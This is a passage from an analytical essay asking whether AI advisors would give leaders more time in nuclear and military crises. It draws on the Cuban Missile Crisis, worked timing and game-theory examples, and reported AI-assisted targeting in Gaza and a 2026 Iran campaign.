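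In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up the "hotline", a direct link between Washington and Moscow, which began working at the end of August. It was a teleprinter line, and each side wrote in its own language. The designers preferred text because a leader on the telephone might misunderstand a remark or answer too quickly, while a leader with a printed message could have it translated properly and ask for advice. The link cut delivery time from hours to minutes without limiting how long the recipient could take to reply, but it could not have helped Savitsky, who was under water and could not receive messages.

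## When fast analysis leaves leaders more time

People who want AI advisors in a crisis hope for a gain like the one the hotline brought. Machines would do the slow preparatory work, and leaders would keep the hours or minutes this frees. Whether they would really have more time depends on the rest of the time budget:

deliberation time = decision window − analysis − checking − carrying out orders

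If the total time available to respond and the time needed to carry out orders stay the same, an AI advisor gives leaders more time to decide only when it saves more time on analysis than it adds in checking.

### What AI can and cannot shorten

Analysis is the easiest part to shorten. In the Air Force's DASH experiments, planning tools took seconds to do work that took people 15 minutes or more. Software can also translate almost instantly, which would have somewhat reduced the long delay in delivering Khrushchev's letter of 26 October 1962.

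AI could also save some of the time that forces need to carry out an order, but less than it saves in analysis. Software can plan routes and loads faster than staff officers can, but ships still need time to reach their destinations. According to Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, American nuclear command still relies on the president's spoken orders, which officers pass down a hierarchy, and it used floppy disks until 2019. Newer equipment would save some time here even without AI.

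Leaders also often have more time to decide when the ships or weapons involved travel slowly. When Kennedy announced the quarantine of Cuba in 1962, many Soviet ships were still crossing the Atlantic, so Khrushchev had time to decide whether to turn them back. A ballistic missile arrives in less than half an hour, and no advisor can lengthen that time.

Consulting allies takes time because their governments have to agree. During the 1961 Berlin crisis, an AI advisor could have drafted compromise wording for the reply to Moscow in a minute, but the British, French and West Germans would still have had to accept it.

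### How long people talked in 1962

Leaders also have to read, listen and argue, and Kennedy's secret recordings give a rough idea of how long this takes. The tapes from 16 to 29 October 1962 run to 1,400 minutes, or about 23 hours, according to the John F. Kennedy Library's *The Papers of John Fitzgerald Kennedy*. Sheldon Stern, who was the library's historian and the first person outside the ExComm to hear them all, puts the total at more than 22 hours (Stern, in *The Cuban Missile Crisis 45 Years Later*). A figure of 43 hours could be right only if it included later meetings, which continued into November. Kennedy did not lift the blockade until 20 November (Miller Center, *JFK and the Cuban Missile Crisis*).

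The discussions probably lasted well over the 23 hours recorded. Kennedy had to switch the recorder on by hand and often did so when a meeting was well underway, according to the Miller Center's *Kennedy Secret White House Recordings*. His advisers also met without him. Some of the recorded time contains no discussion, since one tape ran on in an empty room and the talk on 27 October stops at times while people read and draft.

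Even so, the 23 hours of meetings took up only about 7% of the two weeks. Better software would not have shortened them much, because people talk and listen at roughly the same speed however good their briefing papers are. In the 31-hour missile crisis that MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine, the same meetings would have left about eight hours for sleep, intelligence work, diplomacy and moving the fleet.

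Kennedy's group could have managed with less time. Gibson found that it went over the same options repeatedly, and the Soviet leaders settled their first response in a single night. The tapes from 16 to 19 October, when opinion was moving from an air strike towards a blockade, last only about five and a half hours. A determined group might be able to rethink its first plan in one long day of meetings, though Kennedy's advisers also had untaped meetings and nights to think. A crisis that lasts a weekend leaves time for this but a missile warning does not, so AI could make very different contributions in the two cases.

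### How an advisor could add time

Earlier warning would give leaders more time to decide, because the decision window opens when they learn of a threat. In 1962, two days passed between the U-2 flight over Cuba and Kennedy's briefing. Software that recognised missile sites on film within minutes might have saved him most of a day, but it would still have needed an aircraft to take the photographs. Continuous scanning of satellite images and shipping records might find a deployment like this weeks earlier. It would also detect more threats that came to nothing. Since a crisis begins when leaders perceive a threat, some of these warnings would start crises that would not otherwise have happened.

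Military operations centres can still depend on staff officers who type in reports or read them out over secure telephones, according to Breaking Defense. Once a crisis has begun, an AI advisor could sort the incoming intelligence by matching reports of the same event, setting aside duplicates and flagging contradictions. Leaders would get a usable picture sooner, and staff could spend their time on whatever remained unclear.

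Governments could also use AI to prepare options long before they need them. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, the researcher Leo Keay describes running hundreds of simulated crises on a language model, including a conflict between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030. He gives the model military doctrine, historical cases and material from wargames, and requires it to weigh escalation against restraint. He aims to map the ways a crisis could develop, not to predict which one will occur. In his simulations, decisive victories were rare, and a side tended to use nuclear weapons first when it was about to lose the conventional war in the region, rather than when the state was close to collapse.

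A government that had studied simulations like these would enter a crisis with options its staff had already debated. Kennedy's advisers needed most of a week to work out theirs. Keay reports that he reached similar conclusions from exercises with human players, but he had built insights from such exercises into the simulations, so the agreement is weaker support than it appears. He also says that crises do not follow scripts, so prepared options would probably save the most time in a crisis that resembled one of the simulations.

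An AI advisor might give leaders the most time by showing them which decisions can wait. On 16 October 1962, General Marshall Carter of the CIA told Kennedy that the Soviet missiles in Cuba could be operational within two weeks and could then fire on very little notice, according to a transcript published by Alpha History. Estimates like this one set Kennedy's deadline. An AI advisor could have kept updating its estimate of how long each option would remain workable and listed which other options each would rule out. An air strike, for example, would have ruled out a return to a blockade.

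This could have spared the group some repetition. It could also have hurried Kennedy, and he would have been right to hurry if a better estimate had shown that he had five days instead of ten.

### The supporters' case

The argument for saving minutes is strongest under launch on warning. A state that keeps missiles in silos at known locations may lose them if it waits for an attack to land, so it prepares to fire them while the enemy's missiles are still in the air. An American president could then have less than 20 minutes to decide, according to *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* (Higgins, 2025). Higgins wants governments to use AI to create time for that decision, not to rush it. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, also thinks AI in early warning systems could give leaders more time to de-escalate, though she worries about false alarms.

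General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, argued in autumn 2024 that AI and data analytics "provide decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture". Supporters of AI in nuclear command often cite the need for time, but Cotton did not mention it in that statement. Decision advantage usually means deciding better or faster than an opponent, so a president could have it and still have less time to think than before.

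In a 2025 debate that Breaking Defense covered, former Pentagon official Sarah Mineiro argued that if software can classify a launch and calculate its flight path any sooner, the United States should use it. A long-range missile takes at most half an hour to reach its target, and the time people spend working out what is happening leaves them less time for judgment.

Christopher Ford, a former State Department official responsible for arms control, describes a different benefit in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026). He believes that a president facing a missile warning has a limited menu of prepared strikes, and that staff could do little to change them in a few minutes if the president wanted, say, to spare certain targets. He suggests that AI could put together an alternative and estimate its military effect and the harm to civilians. The president would have no more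 time than before, but could get more questions answered.

Ford admits that these decisions might still be worse than ones made over days with a large staff of experts. He thinks this is the wrong comparison, because no president under a missile warning will have that much time or staff. That seems right, but tailored options are harder to check. Planners can review a prepared strike plan for months, whereas nobody would have reviewed one that software put together four minutes earlier. The president would have to trust it or spend some of the remaining time checking it.

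### A missile-warning example

An example shows how much the time gained depends on checking the AI's assessment. The numbers are invented, though the total is realistic. Suppose 25 minutes pass between the first detection of a launch and the last moment a president can choose to respond before the missiles land. Officers need 8 minutes to assess the warning, 5 to brief the president and 4 to transmit orders, which leaves 8 minutes for deliberation. Now suppose an AI system cuts the assessment to 2 minutes.

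| Minutes | Without AI | AI, no extra checking | AI, 5 minutes' checking | AI, 7 minutes' checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Briefing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Extra checking | 0 | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Transmitting orders | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Left for deliberation | 8 | 14 | 9 | 7 |

An AI system that does the assessment four times as fast saves six minutes. If the extra checking takes five minutes, the president gains one minute, and if it takes more than six, the president loses time.

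The table assumes that each step begins only after the previous one ends. In practice, officers could keep checking while others briefed the president. If five of the seven minutes of checking overlapped with the briefing, only two would count against the window, and the president would have 12 minutes to deliberate. But the briefing would then describe an attack that nobody had confirmed, and a president who has spent five minutes hearing about incoming missiles may find it hard to start doubting that they are real.

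A president could gain far more time by not launching on warning. The deadline applies mainly to missiles in silos, since submarines at sea can retaliate later, and Ford writes that neither Russia nor China yet knows how to find the American ones. A president who trusted the submarines could let the 25 minutes pass and see whether anything landed. The United States might lose its silo missiles in a real attack, but the president would avoid starting a nuclear war over a false alarm. An AI advisor could point this out, but so could any officer in the room, and waiting does not depend on a faster assessment.

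### Why checking may use up the gain

The strongest critics of the time-saving argument doubt that a president would gain any extra time. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) calls the expected time gain in nuclear early warning an illusion because of three limitations of current AI.

Tests measure how often an AI system is right overall and cannot show whether a particular alarm is correct. Because a single false alarm could lead to nuclear war, people would have to check every alarm, however good the system's record. AI systems also make mistakes that people would not. Researchers trying to fool image-recognition software have found images that it gets badly wrong but a person would easily recognise. Many AI systems are also opaque, so an officer who wants to know why the system has reported an attack may have to wait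 for an explanation, or may never get a useful one.

Another invented example shows why a good record is not enough. Suppose a system never misses an attack and gives a false alarm on only one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. Suppose the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in 100,000. Over 100,000 days there would be about ten false alarms and one real attack, so about ten of every eleven alarms would be false.

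During a severe crisis an attack is more likely, which makes an alarm more believable. If the chance of an attack rose to one in 100 on a given day and the system stayed as accurate as before, about 99% of alarms would be real. But the system might become less accurate. Paul Scharre, who once led a Pentagon working group on autonomous weapons policy, argued against Mineiro that nobody has training data for a nuclear war. He thinks a warning system could work well in peacetime and fail when a crisis produced new conditions. If false alarms also rose to one day in 100, about half of all alarms would be false.

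Scharre went further and said that AI cannot adapt to novel conditions. That now seems too sweeping, because general-purpose models have become much better at unfamiliar problems. The lack of data is harder to overcome, because even if a newer system could cope with a real nuclear crisis, nobody could confirm that by testing it in one.

Checking an AI advisor's analysis remains a problem even if the advisor is competent and loyal. If leaders could not tell a flawless advisor from a mediocre one, they would have to spend as long checking either. The time they spend depends on what they know about the system, which may justify much less trust than the system deserves.

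Amoroso and colleagues do not measure how long checking takes, and they write only that it "may" offset the time saved. This is a good reason to doubt that AI would save time, but it does not show that AI would save none. Officers already have to check warnings from systems that don't use AI, so only the extra checking counts against the AI. In the example, the extra checking would have to take more than six minutes to outweigh the time saved.

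The best-known false alarm also suggests that a check can be quick. In September 1983, a Soviet early warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Messmer recounts that Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought the Americans were unlikely to attack with only five, and knew that the system was new and relatively untested. He decided the alarm was probably false and did not report an attack. Unusual sunlight on clouds had triggered the alarm.

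Petrov did not need to understand how the system had reached its conclusion. He relied on his idea of what an American attack would look like and on something he already knew about the system. It helped that he had little reason to trust it. An officer whose AI had been right for ten years would have less reason to doubt it, even without automation bias, the general tendency to accept a machine's output despite signs that it is wrong.

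### The Taiwan workshop

Chivvis and Kavanagh ran a workshop on a Chinese blockade of Taiwan for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington. They offered the participating experts a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain the likely consequences. Much as Amoroso and colleagues would expect, the experts immediately wanted to know more about the system. They needed to understand why it made its recommendations before they could trust them at all, and they wanted to compare its advice with that of the human experts at the table.

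Chivvis and Kavanagh also point out that AI tools produce new data as well as sorting existing data. Each new estimate or proposed action gives people more to authenticate and weigh. They conclude that AI could slow decisions, contrary to the usual expectation.

The workshop is good evidence that people who first meet an AI advisor in a crisis will question it, but weak evidence about how long the questioning would take. The experts were discussing an imaginary assistant in an imaginary crisis, and there was no second group without an assistant to compare times with. Experts on technology may also ask more questions about software than a cabinet would. The workshop was held no later than June 2024, when few officials had used tools of this kind. The Pentagon has since given much of its workforce access to commercial models, largely for office work. That may not prepare anyone to judge advice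 about a blockade, but fewer people would now be meeting such a system for the first time.

Some of the checking in the workshop was unrelated to the American assistant. The scenario included a fake video of Chinese security forces arresting Taiwan's president. Chivvis and Kavanagh expected such a video to create pressure in Congress for a tougher response, perhaps even after someone had debunked it. American leaders would have to deal with fakes like this whether or not they had an AI advisor of their own, so it would be unfair to attribute that time to the advisor. An advisor that was good at detecting fakes might even save some of it.

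### Checking in peacetime

Governments could do much of the checking before a crisis. Chivvis and Kavanagh think that training and experience could determine whether AI helps or harms. People who had worked with a system would know where it does well and where it tends to fail, and could use it faster when time was short.

Officers should be able to answer general questions about a system in peacetime, such as what data it uses, what kinds of mistakes it makes and how often its estimates have been right. They cannot settle in advance whether a particular warning is true. In the missile-warning example, suppose that four of the seven minutes of checking went on general questions. If officers had already answered those, checking would take only three minutes and the president would have 11 minutes to deliberate, three more than without AI.

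Governments can also prepare ways to speed up the remaining checks. Higgins recommends that decision-makers always be able to compare an AI system's conclusions with independent sources, and suggests running several algorithms trained on different data. If two systems each gave a false alarm on one day in 10,000 and their errors were unrelated, both would give a false alarm on the same day once in 100 million days. But their errors would probably be related, because neither system could have learned from a real nuclear war and the same unusual conditions might fool both. If the systems disagreed, officers would also have to work out which to believe.

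Keeping this knowledge up to date may be difficult, because the US government has committed to giving national security staff the most capable models without delay. Each new model may make different mistakes from the last, so staff who have learned the weaknesses of one would have to start again. A government may have to choose between the best model available and a slightly worse one that its staff know well, and the familiar model might well be the better choice for a decision that must be made in minutes.

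A president most needs the training but may get the least of it. Analysts can practise with a system every week, but a president has many other things to do and may have taken office a month before the crisis. Advisers could vouch for the system, as the photo interpreters did for their pictures in 1962.

### When a slower decision is better

Another reply is that AI may slow decisions, but that this is not always bad. Chivvis and Kavanagh suggest that an AI advisor could challenge leaders' assumptions, argue against their preferred plan and make sure they had considered the main alternatives. This takes time, but it might stop a group from fixating on the first option it heard or giving too much weight to the latest report.

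Some checking would then also be useful deliberation. If a minister asks why an advisor expects China to back down, the cabinet learns something about China as well as about the advisor. The time budget counts checking and deliberation separately, but in a real meeting the two would often be hard to tell apart. By contrast, when technicians spend an hour finding out whether someone has tampered with a data feed, ministers learn nothing about what their rival wants.

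Robert Kennedy believed that a rushed decision in 1962 would have been far riskier, which supports the idea that slower can be better, but his account of his own part in the crisis is unreliable. Stern writes in History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings* that Robert Kennedy argues for military action on the tapes from the first day to the last. This counts against the idea that the extra days made him much more cautious. President Kennedy resisted almost unanimous advice to reject the trade over the missiles in Turkey, so the extra time may have mattered mainly because of how the president used it.

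An AI advisor might also discourage the debate that makes extra time worthwhile. One expert at the Taiwan workshop compared using one to having Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, at the table. Chivvis and Kavanagh worry that an analyst would hesitate to contradict a system with such a reputation, especially when time was short. The group might then agree quickly and leave much of its deliberation time unused.

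Organisations can also use the time they save to do more. Ford cites a report that an operator using Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI system for identifying targets, could sign off on as many as 80 targets in an hour, compared with 30 without it. Although the software saved a good deal of work, the operator had only 45 seconds for each target at that rate, instead of two minutes.

A president in a crisis has one large decision to make and no quota to meet, so he or she is less tempted to fill the saved time with more work, but may be more tempted to act early. Chivvis and Kavanagh warn that a government that decides slowly could lose the initiative to its adversary. Leaders who fear this may use the hours AI saves them to move sooner, and if their rival does the same, both sides will have less time to decide.

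## Why two rivals may lose the time they each save

Whether leaders can keep the time an AI advisor saves them depends on what sets their deadline. Sometimes the deadline is physical, as with a missile in flight, which arrives at the same moment however quickly the two governments think. If both have AI advisors, both can finish their analysis sooner and use the time saved to deliberate, without reducing the time the other has.

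In other crises, a government has only until its rival's next move to decide. Suppose it sees troops gathering across its border and wants to choose a response before they cross. If the rival's staff use AI to plan the crossing in a day instead of a week, the troops cross sooner. The defending government then has less time to decide, even though its own analysis takes no longer than before.

Many deadlines depend partly on physical limits and partly on the rival's choice. Kennedy's roughly ten days in October 1962 depended on how quickly Soviet crews could get the missiles in Cuba ready to fire. Better planning in Moscow might have shortened that a little, but the crews would still have had to build the sites. The 48 hours that Vienna gave Serbia to answer its ultimatum in 1914 were entirely Vienna's choice.

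### A deadline that the rival sets

In an invented example, two governments learn of a crisis at the same moment. Each needs 40 hours for analysis and 8 to carry out orders, and its leaders want 24 hours to deliberate, so each is ready to act after 72 hours. Each therefore has a 72-hour window before the other can act. For simplicity, the example leaves out checking for now. The table shows the first government's time.

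| Hours | No AI | AI on one side | AI on both, rival still deliberates for 24 hours | AI on both, rival hurries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision window | 72 | 72 | 36 | 20 |
| Analysis | 40 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Carrying out orders | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Left for deliberation | 24 | 60 | 24 | 8 |

If only the first government has an AI advisor, and it cuts analysis to 4 hours, the leaders have 60 hours to deliberate. If the rival gets the same advisor and its leaders still take 24 hours to deliberate, they will be ready to act 36 hours sooner. That leaves the first government 24 hours to deliberate, the same as with no AI at all. Each side loses the 36 hours it saved on analysis because the other side can act 36 hours sooner.

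The window shrinks to 20 hours only if the rival's leaders also cut their deliberation from 24 hours to 8, which leaves the first government only 8 hours to deliberate too. When two governments work equally fast, the one that deliberates for less time limits how long both can deliberate.

Faster analysis by the rival therefore cancels the time saved, but leaders end up worse off than they were without AI only if they hurry. Anyone who expects two AI advisors to have that effect has to explain why leaders would hurry.

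A government loses more deliberation time by checking its AI advisor's work when its rival doesn't check. If both governments spend 6 hours checking, both are ready 6 hours later and neither loses any deliberation time. If only one checks, it has 18 hours left to deliberate while its rival still has 24.

A mistaken belief that a rival can act quickly can have the same effect as real speed. A government that wrongly thinks its rival can act within 20 hours will limit its deliberation to 8 hours and act at hour 20. The rival, which had planned to take much longer, then has only 20 hours before the other side acts.

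### The burglar downstairs

The main reason to hurry is fear that the other side will act first. Thomas Schelling analysed this fear in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a RAND Corporation paper that became a chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. In the book's example, a man hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

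Two rival governments might each feel a slight temptation to strike first, not enough on its own to make them act. But that temptation could grow as each side considers what the other must be afraid of.

Schelling asked whether fear of attack could build on itself between players who calculate instead of panicking, and found that it mostly could not. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5 and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has some known chance of attacking irrationally or by accident. If that chance is 20% on both sides, both still prefer to hold back. If it rises above 50% on even one side, both attack. Fear between calculating players does not build up gradually. They attack only if the basic risk is high enough to justify it, and further guessing about the other side's guesses adds nothing.

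Schelling got a similar result when the players took turns, but in that version the number of turns can matter. If the chance of an irrational attack is fixed for each turn, more turns mean more total risk. With a 5% chance per turn, the risk from a rival with 13 turns still to come is about 49%, and a fourteenth turn raises it to 51%. That is over the limit in his example, so whoever has the first turn attacks at once. Faster decision cycles would fit more turns into the same crisis. But if the total risk is the same however many turns there are, the extra turns make no difference. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth.

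A real spiral appeared when Schelling let the players be nervous or gave them imperfect warning systems. A warning system can mistake a seagull for a bomber or miss a real bomber, and reducing one error usually increases the other. A government that becomes more afraid of an attack will accept weaker evidence that one has begun. This makes it more likely to attack over a false alarm, so its rival has good reason to accept weaker evidence too.

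AI advisors might help with nervousness if they stayed calm when officials did not. They would not remove the problem with warnings, because someone would still have to decide how much evidence is enough to treat a warning as a real attack. A competent, loyal advisor would recommend acting on less evidence as the danger rose.

### When waiting pays

A simpler game shows how much trust it takes for both sides to wait. Two governments each choose either to wait, using their full deliberation time, or to rush. If both wait, each gets 4. If only one rushes, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both rush, each gets 1. The numbers have no units and only express how good each outcome is.

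| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Government waits** | 4 | 0 |
| **Government rushes** | 3 | 1 |

The table gives the government's own payoffs, and the rival's are the same with the roles swapped. Let *p* be the probability that the rival waits. On average the government gets

waiting: 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*

rushing: 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1

Waiting is better when 4*p* > 2*p* + 1, or *p* > 1/2, where *p* is the probability that the other government waits. Both governments would most like to wait together, but each should wait only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

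The threshold depends on how much the lone first mover gets. If that payoff is *f*, waiting is better when 4*p* > *fp* + 1 − *p*. For any *f* below 4, this gives

*p* > 1 / (5 − *f*)

| Lone first mover gets | Waiting pays if the rival waits with probability above |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/2 |
| 3.5 | 2/3 |
| More than 4 | Never |

Suppose each government thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will wait. With a first-mover payoff of 3, both wait and get 4. If new technology raises that payoff slightly, to 3.5, a 60% chance no longer justifies waiting, so both rush and get 1, even though neither trusts the other any less. Competent and loyal AI advisors would have given both governments good advice in each case.

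Once the first mover's payoff exceeds 4, rushing is better whatever the rival does. Each government then rushes and gets 1, although both would have done better by waiting. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is much harder to escape than the cases where the payoff is below 4. Schelling points out that if his two players could talk and check that they understood each other, they could informally agree not to shoot, and neither would gain by cheating. In a prisoner's dilemma each would gain by cheating, so a promise is not enough. Talking also takes time, and a government that is already rushing may not leave enough.

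In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, expressed the same threshold as a government's "critical risk", the probability of an enemy strike at which it would be indifferent between striking and waiting. In the game above, the critical risk is 1/2 when the first mover gets 3, and falls to 1/3 when the first mover gets 3.5. Ellsberg wanted the critical risk to be as high as possible on both sides, because any warning system sometimes gives ambiguous signs of an attack, and a government with a low critical risk might act on them.

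AI could increase or reduce the advantage of moving first. The advantage would grow if AI let a government plan an operation in hours and finish it before its rival understood what was happening. But if the rival's AI recognised the preparations early, the first mover would gain little. Schelling thought a government could benefit from its enemy having a better alert system, because the government would then have less to gain from surprise and the enemy would have less to fear. He compared the two sides to business partners who distrust each other and keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

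This is a good argument against assuming that speed on both sides always makes things worse. It is strongest when AI speeds up detection and defence more than attack, but there is no general reason to expect that.

The game also leaves out that real governments have more than two options, can watch each other for signs of haste, and have to deal with each other again afterwards. Nobody can measure the payoffs, so a president can't use the thresholds to decide when to wait. But the thresholds do show that a fast rival is dangerous mainly when a government would lose a lot by moving second.

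### Secure forces and moves that can be undone

A secure second strike reduces that loss. Schelling compared the two sides to gunfighters in the Old West. Either man could kill the other, so whoever shot first had a large advantage. If both were sure to live long enough to shoot back with a steady aim, neither would gain much by drawing early. He adds that governments with safe retaliatory forces would have less need to react quickly to a possible false alarm. In his December 1960 magazine article *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, he wanted forces that would not "go off like a match" in a fireworks factory when warning lights flashed.

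If secure forces raise the payoff for moving second in the waiting game from 0 to 1, being hit first is no worse than both sides rushing. Waiting is then better unless the rival is certain to rush, as long as a lone first mover gets less than 4. Ellsberg describes the same limit, at which a government would rather wait even if it were certain the other side would attack. He thought submarines and hardened or mobile missiles could move both superpowers towards it.

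Ellsberg also gives an example of the opposite. Placing unprotected American missiles at fixed sites in Europe would give the Soviets more reason to fear moving second, even though the added forces might seem to deter an attack. The Soviets could easily destroy such missiles in a first strike, so the missiles would add little to American retaliation, but they would do a great deal of damage if the Americans fired them first. The Soviets would therefore need less evidence of an American attack before striking. The American missiles in Turkey that Khrushchev wanted removed in 1962 were of this kind.

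Speed on both sides is also fairly harmless when either side can undo its move. In 1962 ships could turn round at the quarantine line, and Kennedy could lift the quarantine. If a rival's AI advisor helps it announce sanctions or put ships to sea a day sooner, the slower government can usually answer the next day without losing much. It may still feel pressed, because newspapers and legislators will ask why it has done nothing, but it has time to keep thinking.

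A quick seizure of territory is much harder to undo. Once troops hold an island, the government that lost it must start a larger fight to retake it. The first mover gains a lot and the second loses a lot, so waiting makes sense only if each government is very confident that the other will wait too. Secure nuclear forces do not remove this danger and may even make a limited seizure look safer, because neither side expects the other to start a nuclear war over it. Political scientists call this the stability-instability paradox. However, AI would shorten the planning of a seizure more than the seizure itself.

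Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that the more confident a nuclear state is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, the less likely it is to use AI in ways that make escalation at machine speed more likely. A state with little confidence has more to gain from faster warning or automatic control, and may accept less reliable systems to get them. He suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would be more tempted to do so than the United States.

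In his account, the pressure can begin with conventional war. If AI makes such a war very fast, leaders may fear losing before they have time to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. To guard against this, they might adopt launch on warning or pre-delegation, which means authorizing lower commanders in advance to fire. Either policy, adopted before any particular crisis began, would leave a leader less time to deliberate during one.

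Horowitz thinks this is a risk but also gives reasons to doubt it. Governments generally want to keep control of their nuclear weapons, their war plans already allow for conventional defeat, and faster detection of a launch could give leaders more time. He is also less worried than Shanahan that AI will soon expose the forces a second strike depends on. To destroy a mobile missile launcher, an attacker has to find it, pass on its position and hit it before it moves, and do this to many launchers at once. Tracking submarines would take a very large number of sensors and advances in AI, batteries and other technology.

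Horowitz acknowledges that his evidence is thin. Senior American officials have sounded unenthusiastic about AI in core nuclear systems, while Russia, which is weaker in conventional forces, has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons. Both observations fit his argument, but he also suggests that autocratic governments like automation because they distrust their own soldiers, which would explain Russia's interest equally well. His argument seems plausible mainly because it follows from Schelling's and Ellsberg's reasoning about why governments hurry.

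### Twenty seconds for each target in Gaza

No crisis has yet shown what two governments with comparable AI advisors do with the time they save. The closest evidence, from military staffs choosing targets in wars already under way, suggests that organisations often use saved time to do more, even without a fast rival.

The Israeli army used several AI systems, including Gospel and Lavender, to suggest bombing targets in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Amoroso and colleagues discuss reports on these systems that +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call published in 2023 and 2024. In the reports, unnamed people in the army said the targeting division had gone from producing 50 targets a year to 100 a day, more than 700 times as many. One of them compared the work to a factory and said that staff had no time to examine a target in depth and that superiors judged them by how many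 targets they produced.

A source told the magazine that they normally spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. According to the investigation, as quoted in Longreads (2024), officers early in the war did not have to check why the machine had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence. Lavender's reported error rate was about 10%.

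The Israeli army replied that the data was only advisory and that people still made the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). That is consistent with the 20-second figure, since a person can make a decision in that time. But the figure comes from a single anonymous source, and it may not describe how most officers worked or how they worked later in the war. Amoroso and colleagues treat the reports as allegations.

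If the reports are right, pressure from superiors to keep up with the machine set the pace, not physics or a rival's next move. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish a shortage of time that people create, like this one, from the shortage built into a missile warning. Commanders could have given each target an hour and approved fewer of them.

### AI targeting in the Iran war

The United States and Israel began a large air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System, the command and intelligence platform that grew out of Project Maven. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the two countries struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

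Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May that AI had shortened "targeting timelines from days into seconds". Elsewhere in the same testimony, *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), he wrote that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours. The two figures probably describe different tasks, and he did not explain how they were measured. He also gave no figure for how long a person spent deciding on each target, so his testimony can't show whether staff used any of the saved time to think.

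Thirteen thousand targets in a month is about 430 a day. Many teams worked in parallel, so this rate doesn't show how long each target took. Commanders might also have wanted a campaign of that size without the technology. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment thinks the technology did shape the campaign. He told O'Connor that militaries mainly use these systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. That supports his view that rapid strikes don't guarantee success, but it can't show whether a slower campaign would have gone better.

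On the first day of the war, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported 157 deaths, including 123 children. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which people involved in the Pentagon's internal review said that military records still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and that the Maven system had recommended it for attack. They also said that some staff at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had trusted the system's recommendations too much. Work on lists of proposed targets that had taken hours in earlier conflicts now took minutes.

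Staff might have caught the mistake if they had spent the saved hours checking, but an out-of-date record could have misled a slow team as well. Bloomberg also reported that specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site, and linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. An AI system did not make those decisions, although the promise of faster work may have made the checks seem less necessary. As of late October 2026, the Pentagon had not published its findings. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said he believed a person had made the final decision.

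After the strike, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and used more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). If the report is accurate, an organisation can spend some of the time it saves on checking. But Central Command did so after a disaster, in a campaign it could continue with corrected procedures. A government that rushed into a nuclear war might have no chance to correct its procedures afterwards.

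### What people dispute about human approval

American officials and their critics mostly agree that people approve the strikes, but they disagree about how much that approval is worth. In remarks broadcast by Democracy Now!, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI helps leaders make decisions "faster than the enemy can react" and that people will always decide what to shoot and when. David Deptula, a retired general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that what matters is whether AI supports or controls the chain of decisions that leads to a strike.

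Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026, however, warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, because AI also reduces the time they have to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Deptula's distinction then becomes less useful, because a system that formally only supports a decision may control it in practice if the officer has too little time to find a reason to say no.

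Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, says that because of AI, commanders will have to complete their decision cycles much faster (ABC17 News). On this view, the pressure to move fast comes from the war itself, whereas the people quoted about Gaza described pressure from their own superiors. Both may be true in different wars. A crew hunting a mobile missile launcher has to strike before the launcher moves, but a crew targeting a building can wait because the building stays in place.

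### From target lists to heads of government

Target selection is only indirect evidence about how a president or prime minister would behave. Targeting staff make thousands of similar decisions, and superiors can count how many they finish, while a leader in a crisis makes a few unusual ones. The war has usually started by the time the staff begin work, but the leader may still be trying to prevent one. A junior officer also needs permission to spend an hour on a target that normally gets 20 seconds, whereas Kennedy could take most of a week without asking anyone.

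These wars also can't show what happens when each government fears the other's speed, because neither Hamas nor Iran could match its opponent's AI targeting. Such fear might make leaders rush more than the staff in Gaza did, or it might make them more careful, since a rival with nuclear weapons could do far more damage in return.

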